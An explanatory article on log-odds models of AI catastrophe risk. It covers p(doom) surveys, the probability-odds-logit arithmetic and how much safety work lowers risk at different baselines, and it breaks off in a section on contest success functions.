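# Log-odds models of AI catastrophe risk and where additional safety work matters most

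## What does it mean to shift the log-odds of catastrophe?

A log-odds model of catastrophe risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the assumption that a given piece of safety work shifts the log-odds of catastrophe by the same amount, whatever the risk was before. Log-odds express a probability on a scale with no top or bottom, and equal steps on that scale are not equal steps in probability. The same project can therefore reduce the probability of catastrophe a lot when catastrophe is about as likely as not, but hardly at all when it is nearly certain.

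The assumption matters to people who fund or do safety work because it implies that how much a project achieves depends on how likely catastrophe already seems.

### What people mean by AI catastrophe

In most quoted estimates, catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gave probabilities for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but no longer have a real say in what happens to them.

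Under the 2023 survey's wording, a loss of control counts as a catastrophe only if it is permanent. According to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the 2026 International AI Safety Report uses "loss of control" to mean that at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. Regaining control could be expensive or even impossible. A loss of control that was expensive to reverse would be very bad, but it would not be a catastrophe in the survey's sense.

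These estimates are informally called p(doom), a term people use loosely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. The estimate depends on which meaning is used. Freitas Groff (2023) tried to derive starting estimates from comparable past cases, and estimated that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do) would come to control 5% to 60% of humanity's present resources. Freitas Groff's odds of extinction were far lower, and the odds of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, were somewhere between the two.

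Other published figures concern different events. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, from September 2026, is about deaths alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts polled in May and June 2026 considered an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The median expert put the chance of that by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe, and an AI takeover that killed no one would not count as one, so the median expert's 10% and someone's p(doom) of 10% refer to different events.

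### Judgments, and what counts as the baseline

All estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are judgments, because nobody has a record of civilisations that built advanced AI from which to count how many survived. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise states that no "objective" probability is available, only the opinions of people who have thought about the matter. Those opinions cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The review lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, Eliezer Yudkowsky at above 95% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

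The wording of a question somewhat affects the answers, even within one population. In the 2023 survey, the share of respondents who gave a chance above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on which of three similar questions they saw. Hearing arguments can also change people's answers. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard book talk before and after about an hour of talk, moderated conversation and questions. Soares, who gave the talk, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about AI. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 of the 35 who did went up. The audience had chosen to attend, so its estimates are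 weak evidence of what the wider public thinks, but the shift does show how easily such estimates can change.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that such estimates make speculation look like quantitative evidence. It accepts that existential risks are bound to be somewhat speculative, since concrete evidence may arrive too late to act on. The objection applies more to the inputs of a log-odds model than to its arithmetic, which only converts a change in log-odds into a change in probability from a given starting figure. If that figure is little better than a guess, the calculated change in probability is equally unreliable.

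That starting figure, the **baseline risk** *p*, is the probability of AI catastrophe before the work being assessed is added. It may differ from the p(doom) someone gives in an interview. Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which sets aside much of what governments might do. Another forecaster may already have allowed for every safety project likely to happen. A funder weighing one grant needs a figure that includes everyone else's expected efforts but leaves out that grant.

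The **marginal effect** is the change in the probability of catastrophe that a small amount of additional work produces. This effect can be small even when the baseline probability is high. For example, a person can believe that catastrophe is 90% likely and that a particular project will not change that probability.

### Probability, odds and log-odds

A probability compares the chance of an event with all the possibilities. **Odds** compare it with the chance that the event does not happen:

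odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

If catastrophe has a probability of 90%, it is nine times as likely as escape, so the odds are 9 to 1. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, or 1. Odds can be any positive number.

The **log-odds** are the logarithm of the odds. Statisticians also call them the logit, a name Joseph Berkson coined in 1944. Changing the base of the logarithm only changes the unit. Base 2 is convenient because adding one unit, called a **bit**, doubles the odds. Reducing risk by one bit therefore halves the odds of catastrophe.

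| Probability of catastrophe | Odds of catastrophe | Log-odds in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −6.63 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −3.17 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | +3.17 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | +6.63 |

The log-odds scale is symmetrical around 50%. The odds of survival are the reciprocal of the odds of catastrophe, so the two log-odds differ only in sign, and subtracting one bit from the log-odds of catastrophe adds one bit to the log-odds of survival. The log-odds rise without limit as *p* approaches 100% and fall without limit as it approaches zero, so no point on the scale represents certainty.

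The distances in the table look odd to anyone used to percentages. Going from 50% to 90% is a move of 40 **percentage points**, where one percentage point is a change of 0.01 in the probability. Going from 90% to 99% is a move of only nine points, but in log-odds it is slightly longer, at 3.46 bits against 3.17. Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), describes log-odds as a scale that "stretches out" probabilities near zero and one, and credits the observation to Owen Cotton-Barratt.

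Stretching the ends of the probability range changes how large disagreements look. Bengio's 20% and Christiano's 46% are 26 points apart but less than two bits apart, while 95% and 99.9% are only five points apart but nearly six bits. It is doubtful that anyone can tell those last two levels of risk apart by judgment. The Harvard survey did not ask respondents to do so, since its top answer, "Above 95%", covers everything from a little over four bits upwards. Near the ends of the range, then, the log-odds depend on distinctions that surveys may not record and that respondents may not have thought about.

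### The logistic curve

Turning log-odds back into a probability takes two steps. If *x* is the log-odds in bits, the odds are 2 to the power *x*. Odds of *o* to 1 mean *o* chances of catastrophe out of *o* + 1 in all, so the probability is *o* / (*o* + 1). Put together, this gives

*p* = 1 / (1 + 2^(−*x*))

The graph of this formula is an S-shaped curve called the **logistic curve**, with log-odds on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical axis. The curve is almost flat just above 0% on the far left, rises through 50% where the log-odds are zero, and flattens again just below 100%.

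The curve flattens away from 50%, so each further bit changes the probability less. From 50%, one bit raises the probability of catastrophe to 66.7%, and further bits raise it to 80%, 88.9%, 94.1% and 97.0%. The first step adds almost 17 percentage points and the fifth adds less than three. Ten bits above 50%, the probability is 99.9%, and an eleventh bit adds about a twentieth of a point. Howes notes that nearly all the visible movement happens between 0.7% and 99.3%, which is about seven bits either side of 50%.

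The curve by itself only converts probabilities to log-odds and back. Any probability strictly between zero and one has log-odds, so any change from one such probability to another can be written in bits, whatever rule the change follows. The log-odds model adds the empirical claim that the same work shifts the log-odds by the same number of bits at every point on the curve.

### One percentage point, or half the odds

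Suppose one person says that a safety project removes one percentage point of catastrophe risk, and another says that the same project halves the odds of catastrophe. These claims are equivalent at only two baseline levels of risk, though both sound like fixed measures of how good the project is.

Halving the odds changes the probability from *p* to *p* / (2 − *p*). As a hypothetical example, if the baseline is 2%, the odds go from 1:49 to 1:98, and the probability falls to about 1%. If the baseline is 99%, the odds go from 99:1 to 49.5:1, and the probability falls to about 98%. Both changes can be described either as halving the odds or as lowering the probability by about one percentage point.

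Between those two baselines, the descriptions no longer match. At 50%, halving the odds lowers the risk to 33.3%, a fall of almost 17 points, while lowering it by one point takes less than 0.06 bits. Halving the odds lowers the risk by 4.7 points at 10% and by 8.2 points at 90%.

Beyond those baselines the disagreement reverses, because halving the odds of catastrophe removes less than one percentage point of risk. At a baseline of 99.9%, it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a point, to 99.8%. At 1%, it removes about half a point. Removing a whole point there would bring the risk to exactly zero, which no finite number of halvings can do.

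Halving the odds is also different from halving the risk. The two are almost the same for small risks, because the chance of avoiding catastrophe is close to 100% either way. But if the risk is 99%, halving the risk lowers it to 49.5%, while halving the odds lowers it only to about 98%. A claim like "this work cuts the danger in half" is therefore ambiguous when the risk is high.

So a statement about a project's effect needs either a baseline or a rule for converting the effect from one baseline to another. "Lowers the risk by one percentage point, from 50%" and "halves the odds, from 50%" are both complete, but a funder can't tell from either how much the project would have lowered the risk from a baseline of 95%. That requires a theory of how the work affects risk, such as the log-odds model.

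### Where the idea entered AI safety writing

The phrase "logistic success curve" comes from MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2017. In it, Amber, an investor in a start-up building trading drones, asks Coral, a computer security professional, to help secure the drones, although the man in charge of the project sees little need for it.

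Amber hopes that some effort could at least add a few percentage points to the project's chance of success. Coral replies that success probabilities often follow a logistic curve, on which distances are "measured in multiplicative odds, not additive percentage points", and then argues for giving up on projects that are too unlikely to succeed. Coral talks about the odds of success, while writers on AI risk usually talk about the odds of catastrophe, but the mathematics is the same because one is the reciprocal of the other.

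The drones stood in for AI from the start. Yudkowsky introduced the first dialogue in the pair, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), as building on a talk about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. One commenter under the forum copy of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* complained that Coral was being unhelpful because "she wants to use this as analogy for AGIs that go foom", meaning AI that rapidly improves itself. Yudkowsky returned to the scale in 2022, when he proposed measuring "dignity" by humanity's log-odds of survival.

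Coral asserts the curve without arguing for it. The rest of the conversation is about why this particular project is doing so badly, which is a claim about where it sits on the curve. Howes, writing three years later about extinction risk in general, looked for a reason to prefer log-odds to other scales and found mostly mathematical convenience. Howes wanted a scale on which each step down deserves the same spending as the step before, but finished without knowing whether log-odds or any other scale would work that way.

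Does safety work shift the log-odds of catastrophe by a steady amount? If the log-odds model is roughly right, what should donors do, especially those who think catastrophe is very likely?

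## At what level of risk does the same work change the probability most?

If the log-odds model is right, a small project lowers the probability of catastrophe most when the starting risk is 50%. The effect falls off slowly on either side, and at 20% or 80% it is still nearly two-thirds of the maximum. A large project lowers the probability most when the starting risk is higher, and for a very large project the best starting risk can be above 90%.

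### The effect of a small shift

The derivation is simplest in natural logarithms, which have base *e* (about 2.718). One bit is about 0.693 natural units. Suppose a project lowers the log-odds by a small amount *s*, in natural units.

1. Lowering the log-odds by *s* multiplies the odds by *e*^(−*s*). For small *s* this is very close to 1 − *s*, so a shift of 0.01 takes about 1% off the odds.
2. Before the project, catastrophe and survival are in the ratio *p* to 1 − *p*. Afterwards the ratio is *p*(1 − *s*) to 1 − *p*.
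3. The two numbers add up to 1 − *ps*, so the new probability is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).
4. Subtracting the new probability from *p* leaves a fall of *p*(1 − *p*)*s* / (1 − *ps*).
5. When *s* is small, 1 − *ps* is almost exactly 1, which gives

fall in probability ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × *s*

Calculus gives the same answer. Skeptric's blog post *Calculus of the Inverse Logit Function* differentiates the logistic curve and finds that its slope is *p*(1 − *p*).

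The factor *p* makes the effect small when catastrophe is unlikely, because there is little risk to remove. The factor 1 − *p* makes it small when catastrophe is nearly certain. If the risk is 99%, for example, the odds of catastrophe are 99 to 1. A project that cuts those odds by 1% lowers them to 98.01 to 1, which is a risk of 98.99%, so the risk falls by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

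To see where the effect is largest, rewrite the product:

*p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 − (*p* − 0.5)²

The squared term is zero at 50% and positive everywhere else, so the product is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25. The table also gives the effect of a hypothetical project that shifts the log-odds by a hundredth of a bit.

| Baseline risk | *p*(1 − *p*) | Share of the peak | Fall from a hundredth of a bit, in percentage points |
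|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.21 | 84% | 0.15 |
| 15% or 85% | 0.1275 | 51% | 0.09 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.09 | 36% | 0.06 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 4% | 0.007 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.0007 |

The same project changes the probability of catastrophe about 25 times as much when that probability is 50% as when it is 1% or 99%. Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to his own effort, writing in 2022 that he had fought hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely and the probability curve was steeper.

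Statisticians use the peak as a quick check on their models. Getting Genetics Done (2010), a genetics blog, describes the "divide by 4 rule" from a textbook by Gelman and Hill, under which the change in probability is at most a quarter of the shift in natural log-odds. For one bit, the bound is 0.693 / 4, or 17.3 percentage points. A project worth one bit therefore cannot lower the risk by 25 points, whatever the baseline.

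### How near is "near 50%"?

The drop from the peak effect is proportional to the square of the distance from 50%, so the effect changes little near the middle. At 40% or 60% it is 96% of the peak. It stays above half the peak from 14.6% to 85.4%, about 70% of the probability scale, and falls below a tenth of the peak only under 2.6% or over 97.4%.

Many disagreements about p(doom) therefore hardly affect how useful a small project looks. p(1 − p) is 0.16 at Bengio's 20% and 0.248 at Christiano's 46%, so the same project is about one and a half times as effective on Christiano's figure. If a funder is unsure whether the risk is 30% or 60%, settling the question is probably not worth much effort for this purpose.

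Near 0% and 100%, small differences in the risk estimate greatly change the calculated effect of the same work. At 95% the value is 0.0475, and at Yampolskiy's 99.9% it is 0.001, so the effect drops by a factor of almost 48 even though both figures mean that catastrophe is almost certain. The effect drops by the same factor between 5% and 0.1%. A funder who can say only that the risk is "above 95%" therefore can't use the model to estimate even roughly how much a small project achieves.

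### Large shifts do most from above 50%

The formula *p*(1 − *p*) × *s* treats the slope as constant throughout the shift. This is accurate enough for a shift of a hundredth of a bit, but not for a whole bit. The next table compares the formula's estimate with the exact result of halving the odds, a one-bit shift.

| Risk before | Risk after halving the odds | Actual fall, in points | Formula's estimate, in points |
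|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| 80% | 66.7% | 13.3 | 11.1 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 | 17.3 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The formula gives the same estimate for 80% and 20%, but the risk actually falls by 13.3 percentage points from 80% and by 8.9 from 20%. This is because the curve gets steeper as the risk falls from 80% towards 50%, so the later part of the shift lowers the risk more than the earlier part, whereas below 20% the curve flattens and the later part lowers it less.

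A large shift therefore lowers the probability most when it starts above 50% and ends equally far below it. The total fall in probability is the slope of the probability curve added up along the shift, which has a fixed length on the log-odds axis. The slope is highest at 50% and declines equally on both sides. If the shift extends further above 50% than below it, starting slightly lower replaces a flatter piece at the top with a steeper piece at the bottom and so increases the fall.

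Halving the odds reduces risk most when it starts half a bit above 50% and ends half a bit below. Half a bit above 50% means odds of √2 to 1, or a risk of 58.6%. Halving those odds lowers the risk to 41.4%, a fall of 17.2 points, which is only half a point more than the same halving achieves from 50%. Howes initially thought that halving a large extinction probability must be better than halving a small one, since going from 50% to 25% removes much more risk than going from 1% to 0.5%. When the odds are halved instead, a higher starting risk gives a larger reduction only up to 58.6%.

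If safety work divides the odds of catastrophe by some factor, it lowers the probability most when the starting odds equal the square root of that factor. Work that divides the odds by four has the largest effect at a starting risk of 66.7%, which it lowers to 33.3%. Work that divides them by 128, which is seven halvings, has the largest effect at 91.9%, which it lowers to 8.1%. For work that lowers the log-odds by only a hundredth of a bit, the effect is largest at 50.1%, which is why the simple formula puts the peak at 50%.

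Most individual grants are presumably small in this sense. A project that supplies a thousandth of a large programme's effect is best judged by the slope at the level of risk when the project is added. But the programme as a whole needs the exact calculation.

### Agreeing on the progress and disagreeing on its effect

In the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2022 proposal to count progress in log-odds, Christiano compared how much one research success might change each of their risk estimates. If researchers found a practical way to make sense of what an AI model knows about the world, and the method suggested approaches to other hard theoretical problems, Christiano might lower his estimate from 20% to 10%, and Yudkowsky might lower his from 99% to 98%.

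In ordinary percentages, the two seem to disagree about the research. Christiano would say that it cut the risk by half, and Yudkowsky that it cut the risk by about 1%. In odds, the first change is from 1:4 to 1:9, which divides the odds by 2.25. The second is from 99:1 to 49:1, which divides them by 2.02. That is 1.17 bits against 1.01, close to one bit in each case. (Exactly one bit from 20% would leave 11.1%.)

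Christiano concluded from this that there are two questions, how much the research helps to solve the problem and how doomed humanity is anyway. Measuring the research in bits mostly answers the first. The answer to the second depends on the baseline risk, and it explains why the probability falls by ten percentage points in one case and by one in the other.

Another participant in the discussion illustrated the same separation with a combination lock. Suppose two people are trying to open a lock in the dark and can't tell how many dials it has. Learning the first digit makes a correct guess ten times as likely, which is about 3.3 bits of progress, whether the lock has three dials or ten. The chance of opening it on one guess is now 1% with three dials and one in a billion with ten. If one person believes there are three dials and the other believes there are ten, they can agree that the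 clue is worth 3.3 bits even though the second person sees no practical hope of opening the lock.

The reasons for a high or low baseline risk estimate can be quite separate from the merits of any one project. AI Impacts' interview summary, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, lists several of Christiano's reasons for being more hopeful than MIRI. Christiano expected AI built along current lines to be easier to align than MIRI thought, and saw at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve AI safety on paper in advance. Someone could reject both views and still agree with Christiano about how many bits a particular research result shifts the log-odds.

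Christiano's example assumes the agreement, though, because it concerns a success that both people consider incredibly important. Christiano and Yudkowsky have also disagreed about the progress. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano called Yudkowsky "unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability", the study of what happens inside AI models. A pessimist may think that a line of research misses the hard part of the problem, and would then disagree about the number of bits as well as the baseline. If people state both numbers, they can at least see where they disagree. Christiano also offered an argument, involving an unknown threshold, on the separate question of whether a project is worth the same number of bits at 20% and at 99%.

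### Increasing returns above 50%

When the risk is well above 50%, each further halving of the odds lowers the probability by more than the one before. Economists call this increasing returns. If a programme starts at 99% and halves the odds seven times, the first halving lowers the probability by about 1 percentage point and the seventh by about 17.

| Halvings completed | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of survival | Points removed by this halving |
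|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | – |
| 1 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 96.1% | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 92.5% | 7.5% | 3.6 |
| 4 | 86.1% | 13.9% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 75.6% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| 6 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 14.8 |
| 7 | 43.6% | 56.4% | 17.1 |

At first, each halving of the odds of catastrophe almost doubles the chance of survival, so the reductions in risk almost double too. They grow more slowly as the risk approaches 50%. The seventh halving takes the risk below 50% and reduces it the most. An eighth would reduce it by 15.7 percentage points, and each halving after that would reduce it by less.

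Starting from 99%, the seven halvings lower the risk by 55.4 percentage points, an average of 7.9 each, but the first lowers it by less than one. A pessimist who estimated the programme's total effect by multiplying the first reduction by seven would therefore underestimate it about eightfold. The same seven halvings would lower a 50% risk to 0.8%, a smaller fall of 49.2 points. Pessimists are therefore right to expect little from a small amount of safety work, but a very large amount can reduce the risk substantially.

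The forum essay *concave and convex altruism* describes the general problem of how returns to charitable spending vary with scale. Many projects have an S-shaped graph of results against inputs, like a gold mine where the first diggers mostly remove earth. With such projects, always giving to whatever achieves most with the next dollar is "myopic", because a project that starts slowly may overtake one that starts well. The essay also notes that some problems can be too neglected for a small contribution to do much good.

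The first halving is still not valuable by itself. If the programme stops after three steps, the risk has fallen by only 6.5 points, to 92.5%. The large gains come only if somebody completes the later steps, so a funder considering a large programme has to ask who will pay for the rest.

A funder's baseline should already include the work that others are expected to do. If others are expected to provide six of the seven halvings of the odds, the baseline is 60.7%, not 99%, and the remaining halving lowers the risk by 17.1 percentage points. The order of the halvings doesn't matter, because the total shift is the same. A funder who still puts the risk at 99% after allowing for everyone else's work has already concluded that the other six halvings most likely won't happen.

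In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano advises people who think the situation looks doomed to maximise the log-odds of success, as a robust way of taking advantage of lucky breaks. In the table, if luck provides six halvings of the odds that nobody predicted, a further halving that looked worth one percentage point is worth 17. How much weight to give such cases depends on how uncertain the original 99% estimate was.

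Increasing returns also favour gambles. From 99%, a project certain to deliver three halvings of the odds lowers the risk by 6.5 points. A project with an even chance of delivering six halvings or none has the same expected number of bits, but lowers the risk by 19.1 points on average. From 50%, the certain project does better, lowering the risk by 38.9 points compared with an average of 24.2 for the gamble. *Concave and convex altruism* notes that, with increasing returns, a donor who cares only about expected impact could even have reason to bet the whole budget at roulette. Adding up expected bits is therefore reasonable for comparing small projects at one baseline, but works poorly for large, risky ones.

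The table shows returns per halving, but funders spend money and people's time. If every halving costs the same, returns per dollar rise as the table suggests. Early halvings may well take less money and time than later ones, because researchers tend to do the easier work first. *concave and convex altruism* sets out a common simple model in which progress grows with the logarithm of total inputs, so each doubling of inputs adds the same amount of progress. Suppose that each doubling of all the effort spent so far halves the odds of catastrophe. Each halving then takes twice as much effort as the one before. If the first takes one unit of effort, it removes 1.0 point per unit, while the fourth removes 0.8 per unit and the seventh less than 0.3.

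On those assumptions, the increasing returns disappear, even when the starting risk is 99%. They reappear only if doubling the total effort lowers the log-odds of catastrophe by more than one bit. A pessimist who wants to justify a large programme by its later steps therefore has to argue both that somebody will take those steps and that they will not require too much effort.

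## Why might safety work act on the log-odds?

The best argument for the log-odds model is a short one that Christiano made in 2022. It assumes that alignment succeeds if the quality of the research exceeds an unknown threshold. If uncertainty about that quality has one particular shape, the same work shifts the log-odds of catastrophe equally at every level of risk. With other plausible shapes, the work still reduces risk most when the risk is near 50%, but its effect when the risk is 99% can be much larger or smaller than the log-odds model implies.

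People have also compared safety work to gathering evidence, opening a lock and competing against a rival. These comparisons support a constant shift in log-odds only under conditions that AI safety may not meet.

### Clearing an unknown bar

Suppose that solving alignment takes research of at least quality *T*, and that catastrophe follows if the research falls short. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be. Christiano assumed that its quality follows a **logistic distribution**, a symmetric bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution, and that more work raises the mean, *m*. Let *b* measure the width of the curve. The constant shift then follows in three steps.

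1. For a logistic distribution, the probability that quality falls below *T* is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*T* − *m*)/*b*)).
2. This is the logistic curve again, so the log-odds of catastrophe, in natural units, are (*T* − *m*)/*b*. They equal the expected shortfall divided by the width of the uncertainty.
3. Work that raises the mean by *d* cuts the shortfall by *d*, so the log-odds fall by *d*/*b*.

The result, *d*/*b*, does not depend on *T*. People who disagree about how hard alignment is can therefore agree on how many bits a project is worth. Suppose the mean is 50 and ten points of quality are worth one bit. Someone who puts the bar at 60 thinks the odds of catastrophe are 2 to 1, and someone who puts it at 120 thinks they are 128 to 1. A project that raises the mean by ten points halves the odds for both. The first person's estimate of the risk falls from 66.7% to 50%, and the second's from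 99.2% to 98.5%.

If people are also unsure where the bar is, we must also assume that the gap between quality and the bar follows a logistic distribution, because separate logistic uncertainties about quality and the bar don't combine to give an exactly logistic gap.

The argument also requires that the work not change the width of the bell. Some work might make the results more variable without making them better on average, for example by moving researchers from safe projects to speculative ones. If that doubled the width, the log-odds would halve, and a 99% risk would fall to 90.9%. A 50% risk would stay the same, and a 1% risk would rise to 9.1%. So whether such work helps, and how many bits it is worth, depends on the starting risk.

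### The shape of the uncertainty

A small improvement in research prevents catastrophe only if the research would otherwise have just missed the bar. The marginal effect is therefore proportional to the probability density at the bar. For a logistic distribution this density is *p*(1 − *p*)/*b*, which is the source of the familiar *p*(1 − *p*), but other distributions give different formulas.

The table compares the logistic distribution with the normal distribution and with the Cauchy distribution, a bell curve with very heavy tails. Each figure is the effect of a small improvement as a share of its effect at 50%. (The Cauchy distribution has no mean, so there the work moves the centre.)

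| Baseline risk | Logistic | Normal | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 64% | 70% | 35% |
| 90% | 36% | 44% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.001% |

All three peak at 50%, but they differ greatly near certainty. At 99%, the same improvement has almost 70 times as much effect under the normal distribution as under the Cauchy. A project that shifts the log-odds by 0.01 bits at 50% would shift them by about 0.017 bits at 99% if the uncertainty is normal, but by only 0.00025 bits if it is Cauchy.

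Heavy tails make the work less effective, even though they make surprisingly good results more likely. The comparison holds the risk fixed at 99%, so all three distributions leave the same 1% chance of success. In the normal case, the bar is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and that 1% lies mostly just beyond it. In the Cauchy case, the bar is about 32 widths from the centre, and the 1% is spread thinly over a very long range, so moving the centre slightly closer to the bar raises the chance of success very little.

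There is no strong reason to prefer the logistic distribution. If research quality were the sum of many small independent contributions, the central limit theorem would make it approximately normal. If it depended mostly on rare breakthroughs, the tails might be much heavier. The symmetric hump is also an assumption. If every quality within some range were equally likely, each equal improvement would reduce the risk by the same number of percentage points until it reached zero. If the distribution were lopsided, improvements could have their greatest effect at a risk well away from 50%.

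Data are unlikely to settle whether the right curve is the logistic or the probit, the corresponding curve for normal uncertainty. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review attempts to tell the two apart in *Contest Functions*. In the 1960s, one pair of researchers found that the probit predicted three sets of data considerably better, while another researcher found the logistic more accurate on all six sets examined. A later survey concluded that a convincing statistical test would need an unrealistic amount of data, and a study of the 1986 National League baseball season found little difference between the curves. Zorn (2016), in *Four Reasons To Use Logit*, cites textbook advice that the two differ noticeably only when many observations have extreme probabilities. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely needs to know the curve at those extremes, but has no comparable record of outcomes to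 test it against.

Research quality also has no natural unit, so any continuous distribution of it can be made logistic by stretching some parts of the scale and squeezing others. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that equal amounts of work move the whole distribution equal distances along the stretched scale, which is very close to assuming the log-odds model. Christiano's argument is still useful because it turns an abstract claim about log-odds into a more concrete one about how research succeeds. But someone who doubts the log-odds model has no particular reason to accept the logistic distribution either.

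### Evidence

Log-odds are the natural scale for evidence. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the **likelihood ratio**, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability if not. A test result that is twice as likely if catastrophe is not coming halves the odds of catastrophe for both an optimist and a pessimist, as long as they agree about the test, whatever else they believe about AI.

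This rule is exact, but it describes how to update an estimate of the risk, while safety work is supposed to change what happens. No test can be expected in advance to lower the estimate, because the possible results have to average out to the starting estimate. Suppose the estimated risk is 50% and a test will either halve or double the odds, with equal probability. The estimate will then be either 33.3% or 66.7%, and the average is still 50%. A safety project that could not be expected to lower the risk would be a waste of money, unless the information it produced helped somebody act differently.

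Many research results both help reduce the risk and provide evidence about how large it is. In Christiano's example, a practical way to understand what an AI model knows would give people a new tool, and it would also be a sign that alignment is easier than they feared. Bayes' rule describes only the effect of the evidence. If the risk estimate falls by one bit after such a success, part of that drop comes from learning that the problem was already easier than expected, which would have been true without the research.

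Safety work can act on the odds when the outcome depends on persuading somebody. Jia and colleagues describe a model by Skaperdas and Vaidya in which a prosecutor and a defendant spend effort on producing evidence, and the court uses that evidence to update its estimate of the odds of guilt. If the court convicts with a probability equal to its final estimate of the probability of guilt, a given improvement in the evidence multiplies the odds of conviction by the same factor whatever the court believed at first. Safety work aimed at convincing a government that a system is dangerous might have a similar effect on the government's decision. But the result depends on how effort produces evidence. In another version of the model, effort only raises the chance of finding one piece of evidence of fixed strength, and the prosecutor's effort then adds directly to the probability of conviction while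 the defendant's subtracts from it.

### Locks and swimmers

Learning a digit of the combination lock described above is real progress towards opening it, so the lock seems to avoid this difficulty. But each digit multiplies the chance of opening the lock on one guess by ten. That is nearly the same as multiplying the odds by ten while success is unlikely, but very different once it isn't.

With three dials, the chance of a correct guess starts at one in a thousand. The last column shows the result if each digit instead multiplied the odds of success by ten.

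| Digits known | Actual chance of success | Bits gained from the last digit | Chance if each digit multiplied the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 3.33 | 0.99% |
| 2 | 10% | 3.46 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 100% | unlimited | 50.0% |

The two columns of probabilities agree closely for the first two digits. After the third, the lock is certain to open, whereas a constant shift in log-odds leaves an even chance of failure. The lock is an example of the survival-ratio model, in which a piece of work multiplies the chance of survival by a fixed factor. At a 99% or 99.9% risk, the two models give almost the same answer for one more digit, so a pessimist can treat them as the same. Their answers differ for the later steps of a large programme, which remove most of the risk.

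Another participant in the 2022 discussion offered an analogy. A plane has crashed in the ocean, and the survivors know that land lies to the west but not how far. An optimist thinks it is a few miles away and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand, but they agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west. The analogy has the same structure as the threshold model, with distance in place of research quality.

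However, people who agree on how many miles a swimmer gains may still disagree on how many bits of log-odds that adds, because the value of a mile depends on how swimmers fail. Suppose that each mile carries the same 10% chance of drowning. Someone ten miles out has a 34.9% chance of reaching land, and being one mile closer raises it to 38.7%. From a hundred miles the chance is about 1 in 38,000, and a mile closer it is about 1 in 34,000. At any distance, being a mile closer multiplies the chance of survival by 1.11, so this example fits the survival-ratio model. For each mile to shift the log-odds by a constant amount, the total distance a person can swim has to follow a logistic distribution, which is Christiano's assumption again. The story supports the advice to keep swimming, but so would almost any model in which effort helps.

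### Safety against capability as a contest

For decades, economists have studied the similar question of how a rival's effort affects its chance of winning. They call a formula for this a **contest success function** and apply it to wars, lawsuits, elections and sport. Both main formulas use log-odds.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed that the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two sides' efforts. If *C*₁ is one side's effort, *C*₂ is the other's and *k* measures how decisive effort is, then

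log-odds of winning = *k*(*C*₁ − *C*₂)

Each additional unit of effort then adds the same amount to the log-odds, and it raises the chance of winning most when the sides are equal. Hirshleifer had military experience in mind, where going from slightly weaker than the enemy to slightly stronger brings an enormous gain. The older formula, from the economist Gordon Tullock, uses the ratio of efforts. With *m* in place of *k*, it amounts to

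log-odds of winning = *m*(log *C*₁ − log *C*₂)

Here each doubling of effort adds the same number of bits. Going from 10 units to 20 adds as many as going from 100 to 200, so a dollar buys fewer bits the more a side has already spent. With *m* = 1, this is the earlier assumption that each doubling of total effort halves the odds of catastrophe.

If safety and capability are the two sides of such a contest, the choice between these formulas matters a great deal to a pessimist. The table uses hypothetical amounts to show the effect of one more unit of safety effort under Tullock's formula with *m* = 1.

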